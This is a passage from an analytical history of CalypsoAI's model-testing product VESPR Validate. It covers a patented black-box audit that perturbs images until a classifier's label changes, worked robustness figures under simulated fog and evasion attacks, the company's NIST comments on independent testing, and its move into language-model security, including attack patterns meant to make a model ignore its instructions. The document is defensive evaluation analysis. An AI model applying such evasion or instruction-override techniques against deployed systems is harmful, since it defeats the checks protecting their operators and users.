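A week before that first robustness patent, the office had issued a related one to Ardulov, Serebryany, Gibian and Tyler Sweatt. *Artificial intelligence adversarial vulnerability audit tool* describes software that receives an image the model classifies in a known way, for example as a ship. The software alters the image with a perturbation algorithm, a rule for making small changes, and submits the result to the model. If the model still classifies it as a ship, the software alters the image again. When the classification changes, the software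 stops and shows the user which alterations were needed.

This is an evasion attack carried out on the owner's behalf. It is more useful than a pass-or-fail test because it shows how much a picture must change before the model fails. A model that fails only after heavy distortion is harder to fool, at least for that algorithm, than one that fails after a barely visible change. The procedure as described is a black-box test, so a tester could use it on a vendor's model.

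There is no direct evidence that VESPR used the methods in these patents, although the audit procedure resembles both the attack generator and Validate's evasion tests. In the statement hosted by IARPA, CalypsoAI listed the two 2020 patents and described Validate a few paragraphs later, without saying that Validate used the patented methods. Companies often patent methods that they never build into a product.

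### What the scores can and cannot tell a buyer

Suppose a buyer has received a report from such a test. All the numbers in this example are invented. The model labels aerial photographs, and the tester has 1,000 of them with known answers. In clear conditions the model gets 940 right, or 94 percent. With simulated fog added to the same photographs it gets 800 right, or 80 percent. If the buyer expects fog 30 percent of the time, the expected accuracy is

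0.7 × 94% + 0.3 × 80% = 65.8% + 24.0% = 89.8%.

By this calculation, the model would get about 102 of every 1,000 photographs taken in use wrong. Sixty of those errors would be in fog, although fog affects fewer than a third of the photographs. The estimate depends on how often fog is forecast to occur. If it affects 60 percent of the photographs, accuracy drops to 85.6 percent.

*Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models* (2020) develops a general version of this approach. The method is to define scenarios for how a model will be used, test the model in each one, and combine the likelihood of the scenario with the estimated damage from the model's errors. It includes damage because some errors are more harmful than others. A baggage scanner that mistakes a hairdryer for a weapon wastes a few minutes, while the opposite mistake could lead to deaths.

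The tester then runs an evasion attack on the 940 photographs that the model got right in clear conditions. The attack flips 611 of them to a wrong answer, which leaves 329 correct out of 1,000, or 32.9 percent. A buyer who averages attacks in, as one would fog, could miss the size of this drop. If someone attacks one photograph in a hundred, the expected accuracy falls only from 89.8 to about 89.2 percent.

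This average is flawed because attacks are deliberate, unlike fog. A smuggler will alter only the bag with contraband in it, not the other 99 in the queue, and can choose an alteration that is known to work. The model's accuracy under attack is zero on the 611 photographs where the attack succeeds, and a well-prepared attacker would use those. Attacks may also become more frequent when a model is easy to fool, because people have more reason to try. The buyer is better off keeping the two figures separate: 89.8 percent accuracy in ordinary use and 32.9 percent under attack.

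Even 32.9 percent may be too high, because the model faced only one attack. If a second attack, with the same limit on how much it may change an image, flipped 120 of the photographs that survived the first, only 209 would be left, or 20.9 percent. Adding attacks can lower this number but never raise it, so the score from any fixed set of attacks is an upper bound on how well the model would do against the best possible one. A model that passes the test may still have weaknesses that these attacks, run with this much effort, did not find.

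The weather tests have a milder form of the same problem. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) extends robustness to "varied and unexpected" conditions, but a list of simulations covers only the conditions somebody expected. If the list leaves out dust storms, a good score is little evidence of how a model will perform in one.

Some researchers have tried to guarantee that a model is robust instead of testing it against a list of attacks. AIhub's *Provably safe certification for machine learning models under adversarial attacks* (2025), an interview with the researcher Chen Feng, introduces a method called PROSAC. Feng says it can certify that a model will withstand any kind of attack, "not just a few specific ones", with a statistical limit on the risk. CalypsoAI had promised something similar in its 2019 email. It later described Validate in more restrained terms,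 as a way to run stress tests.

### Published evidence that VESPR worked

No one appears to have published an independent measurement of VESPR's results. The CIFAR-10 figures came from CalypsoAI's own chief executive. The research firm Gartner named CalypsoAI a "Cool Vendor" in July 2022, but that is an analyst's recommendation, and VentureBeat mentions no test behind it. The most useful study would have compared VESPR's predictions with how the models later performed, for example by checking whether models that did well in simulated fog also did well in real fog. A simpler study could have run Validate and IBM's free tools on the same models to see which found more weaknesses.

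In 2022 CalypsoAI told NIST that having a team attack an AI system by hand usually takes at least 8 to 15 months, and that automation could cut this to "days or even hours". John Nestler, who managed the company's federal sales partnerships, wrote under LaBella's post that VESPR and One Stop Systems' hardware reduced testing from months to hours in many cases. The later statement hosted by IARPA gives "60x-80x performance gains" over manual testing. If that means speed, 8 to 15 months would shrink to between three and eight days, which fits "days" much better than "hours". CalypsoAI did not publish the timings behind any of these figures. Some saving is plausible, since a computer can alter thousands of images faster than a person can, but human attackers may also try things that the software's 15 or so tests don't cover.

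## The case for independent testing, and the turn to language models, 2021 to 2023

In March 2022 NIST published a first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI, and invited comments until 29 April. The agency warned readers not to use the framework to certify AI systems. CalypsoAI had sent NIST comments in 2019 and 2021, but its response to this draft contains its fullest argument for having someone other than the developer test a model.

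### From the seller's word to independent testing

CalypsoAI wrote that organisations often buy a model that a vendor has already set up, so they "only have the vendor's word" that it will work. Because they don't know how the vendor trained it, they may not notice that it is easy to attack or inaccurate in real conditions. In the company's view, organisations that built their own models lacked consistent, easily understood measures of performance.

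Even an honest vendor's figures may not apply where the buyer wants to use the model. CalypsoAI gave the example of a drone algorithm that works over Afghanistan and then has to work over Ukraine, where the ground looks different. Mitchell Sipus had described a civilian case in a sponsored 2021 article for CalypsoAI, in which a government office buys an algorithm to guide its investments in public housing. Data from one part of the country then turn out to differ slightly, or a drought slowly displaces thousands of people. "Performance scores will remain high", Sipus wrote, while the office misspends millions of dollars.

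CalypsoAI concluded that testing should be independent, standardised, automated and done before a model is deployed. It asked NIST to rename a stage in the draft from "Test & Evaluation" to "Independent Test & Evaluation". It also wanted developers to do a separate round of testing before this stage, and organisations to keep testing models once they were in use.

The company presented all this as a way to deploy AI faster. Sipus wrote that doubts about reliability were slowing federal AI programmes "to a snail's pace". In its comments to NIST, CalypsoAI opposed any process that required several people to approve each deployment. In June 2022 it called the failure of models to reach production one of the biggest issues facing AI and offered its testing as the solution. Gibian, by contrast, had said in 2019 that organisations should slow down where lives are at stake.

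The two positions are compatible if testing quickly clears good models and stops bad ones. But a company that promises faster adoption will find it awkward to tell a customer that a model isn't ready. CalypsoAI does not appear to have published an example of a model that failed its tests and stayed out of use.

### How well the argument holds up

The complaint about vendors is sound. The final version of NIST's guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), also warns that a developer may not be open about how it measured a system's risks. But a buyer with enough skilled staff and labelled data can run its own trial before paying, without hiring a testing company. CalypsoAI's best answer is that many agencies have neither the staff nor the data, which is often why they buy models.

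Who runs the test also matters. In a January 2023 release, CalypsoAI (2023) called VESPR Validate an "independent, third-party testing and validation tool", but data scientists could run the software themselves. If a vendor chooses the test data and settings, runs the software on its own model and sends the buyer the report, the buyer is still relying on the vendor. Such a report would be stronger evidence than the vendor's own figures because an outside firm designed the tests, and it would be stronger still if the buyer chose the data.

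There is good evidence from outside the company that models fail when conditions change. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article on the news site Defense One, described an experimental Air Force program for recognising targets. The program performed well in perfect conditions but much worse with a different sensor and viewing angle. A later Military Times account put its accuracy at roughly 25 percent, although its own confidence rating was 90 percent. Major General Daniel Simpson, who had disclosed the test, called the program "confidently wrong".

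That result is similar to CalypsoAI's drone example. However, it supports testing with different data, and would do so equally well if the program's own developers had run the test. The case for independent testing rests on the seller's incentives, and changing conditions add little to it.

The drought in the housing example is harder to test for. A tester can add fog to a photograph of a truck, and the correct label is still "truck." If a drought forces thousands of people to move, the best place to invest may change, and nobody knows the right answer at the time of the test. The drought may also start long after the purchase. Monitoring the model in use, which CalypsoAI also recommended, would have a better chance of catching the problem. Sipus mentioned tests for snow and hacking, but did not explain how VESPR would test a housing model.

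CalypsoAI made a technical mistake about metrics. It called F1, precision and recall "arbitrary" and wrote that they show only how a model performs on its training data. In fact, anyone can calculate them on any data with known answers. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

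In an invented example, a model is used to find trucks in two sets of aerial photographs, one of Afghanistan and one of Ukraine, each containing 100 trucks. In the Afghanistan set it marks 100 objects as trucks and is right about 90, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.90. In the Ukraine set it marks 80 and is right about only 40, so precision falls to 0.50, recall to 0.40 and F1 to 0.44. The ordinary metrics show the failure once someone has labelled photographs of Ukraine.

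NIST may have contributed to the confusion. In the draft, which the technology consultancy Avanade returned with notes, the agency defined accuracy as how well a model captures a relationship in its training data. It then listed F1, precision and recall as ways to examine accuracy. CalypsoAI's claim is also close to the truth, since developers usually calculate these scores on data from the same source as the training data. VESPR's own remedy was to measure the same metric, accuracy, again on altered images.

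The company's claim that automation cuts months of manual attacks to days or hours also comes from these comments, which cite no project, customer or study for it. A better argument for automation does not depend on exact timings. Vendors update their models, and an agency that has to wait months for each test will probably stop testing the updates. Software can test every version, even if it misses some weaknesses that a human team would find.

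CalypsoAI contradicted itself on the role of experts. NIST's draft included a step in which subject experts help check that a system works as intended in its setting. CalypsoAI replied that a standardised process would make a separate step for expert feedback unnecessary, and that automation removes subjectivity from individual cases. But it also wrote that experts understand the conditions of a mission and should decide whether to deploy the model. Its own test process also relied on people to choose the settings and pass thresholds.

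These judgements can change the result. A model that passes in light fog may fail in heavy fog, and somebody has to choose which to simulate. CalypsoAI's objection makes more sense as a worry about delay. If experts agree on settings and thresholds in advance, their decisions are still subjective, but they don't need to meet again for every test.

CalypsoAI sold automated third-party testing, and its proposals would have made such testing a normal step in buying AI. It was open about this commercial interest, and told NIST that its experience in the business showed such a process was possible. That experience may have taught it things that others didn't know, but the weakest parts of its argument, on saving time and doing without expert feedback, were also the parts that most favoured its product.

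### The 85 and 87 percent figures

CalypsoAI used two statistics to show how badly AI projects were going. In the comments to NIST, it cited Gartner for the claim that 85 percent of AI projects would "deliver erroneous outcomes" by the end of 2022. The figure comes from a press release of 13 February 2018, in which Gartner (2018) predicted such outcomes "through 2022" because of bias in data, algorithms or the teams managing them. Gartner did not explain in the release how it arrived at the figure. Only 4 percent of the chief information officers it surveyed had put AI into use, so there was little experience to base a forecast on.

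CalypsoAI offered the forecast as evidence of a "deployment gap", meaning that too few models reach users. The forecast doesn't measure that gap, because a project can deliver erroneous outcomes after people have started using it. In its June 2022 release, the company repeated the number without the original date or the reference to bias, which made a four-year-old prediction look current. Packt's *Avoiding AI failure* describes how many articles went further and turned the forecast into a claim that 85 percent of AI projects "fail to deliver".

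The other figure, that 87 percent of data science projects never reach production, appeared in a graphic beside Sipus' article. People usually trace it to VentureBeat (2019), a report on a conference panel with Deborah Leff of IBM and Chris Chapo of the clothing retailer Gap. The report puts the share of projects that reach production at only 13 percent but cites no source.

CalypsoAI's graphic listed four causes: a lack of trust, of understanding, of support from leaders, and of robustness and security. The panellists mentioned leadership, but otherwise blamed poor collaboration and data that departments kept to themselves. The report does not quote either panellist blaming untested or insecure models.

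Chapo told one story that supports testing. Gap's data scientists developed an algorithm to work out which clothing sizes to stock, and an engineer rewrote it in another programming language. About four years later, the company discovered that the algorithm had been broken for three and a half years. It had reached production, so it would have counted among the successful 13 percent.

In a later survey, Gartner (2022) reported that an average of 54 percent of AI projects made it from pilot to production. That doesn't directly contradict the 87 percent figure, since some projects end before they reach a pilot. In *Survey*, an article about a 2023 poll of data scientists, Siegel reports that only 32 percent said their models usually deploy, and 22 percent said so of models meant to make something new possible. These are shares of respondents, not projects, so they can't confirm the 87 percent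 figure. Failure to deploy was probably common, but nobody had measured it well enough to give such an exact number.

Siegel blames poor planning and managers who can't see what a model would do for them. Only 49 percent of the data scientists said that the managers who approve models usually know enough to make an informed decision, and only 48 percent said that their organisation usually measures how its projects perform. These answers are better evidence for CalypsoAI's case than either statistic it used, because they suggest that decision-makers needed clearer information. A plain-language test report might have helped them, but a test in simulated snow won't settle a manager's doubts about whether a model will save money.

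### What NIST adopted

NIST published the final framework in January 2023. It gave CalypsoAI some of what the company had asked for:

| CalypsoAI's request | Final framework |
|---|---|
| Test models before deployment and keep testing them | Test before deployment and regularly in operation |
| Make independent testing a named stage | Involve independent assessors or in-house experts who did not build the system |
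| Measure performance on unseen data | Use realistic test sets and document where the results may not apply |
| Standardise and automate testing | Use objective, repeatable or scalable processes, with no prescribed method |
| Drop the separate step for expert feedback | Consult experts when planning tests and interpreting results |
| Give guidance on acceptable thresholds | Leave thresholds to human judgement |

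CalypsoAI had the most to gain commercially from certification requirements, which it had hoped for in its Navy proposal, but NIST created none. An agency could follow NIST's framework by having its own staff test models, or ignore the framework altogether, because it is voluntary.

CalypsoAI was also wrong to tell NIST that independent testing was missing from the draft. The draft already included an assessment of whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks, "ideally" by an independent third party or by experts other than the system's front-line developers. BSA, a software industry group, noticed the passage and asked NIST to give independent review more prominence. CalypsoAI could fairly have objected that a single mention in a table, qualified by "ideally", was too weak.

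The final text is somewhat stronger. NIST added that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. It also replaced its definition of accuracy, which had referred to training data, and so addressed the real problem behind CalypsoAI's complaint about metrics. NIST had held three workshops and taken comments on two drafts, so there is no way to tell whether CalypsoAI influenced either change.

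### From VESPR to language models

CalypsoAI was still promoting VESPR Validate in January 2023. In June it announced $23 million in new funding, again led by Paladin, to develop security for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It put its total funding at $38.2 million. Its new product, Moderator, monitored employees' use of language models and blocked confidential information from reaching public ones. The funding announcement did not mention VESPR, but Serebryany used the earlier work as a credential, telling VentureBeat that the company was "battle-tested".

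In September 2025 F5, which sells technology for running and protecting applications, announced it would buy CalypsoAI for $180 million. SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025) reported that the price was more than four times what the start-up had raised. Donnchadh Casey was CalypsoAI's chief executive by then.

F5 launched its AI Security Platform in June 2026 (F5, 2026). According to *F5 CEO On Massive AI Security Opportunity* (Alspach, 2026), the platform's attack testing came from CalypsoAI, as did its guardrails, which block unwanted inputs and outputs while a model is in use.

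F5's software most clearly resembles VESPR in using automated attacks to test AI systems before deployment. VESPR altered images, whereas F5's software uses more than 140,000 attack patterns, such as text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. F5 also kept the idea of a record that people can audit later. Its announcement describes nothing like the simulated weather or the work on radar and baggage images.

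CalypsoAI had warned buyers against relying on a seller's claims about its own model. The case for independence is weaker now, because F5 tests other companies' models but has a commercial reason to find faults, since it also sells the guardrails that fix them.
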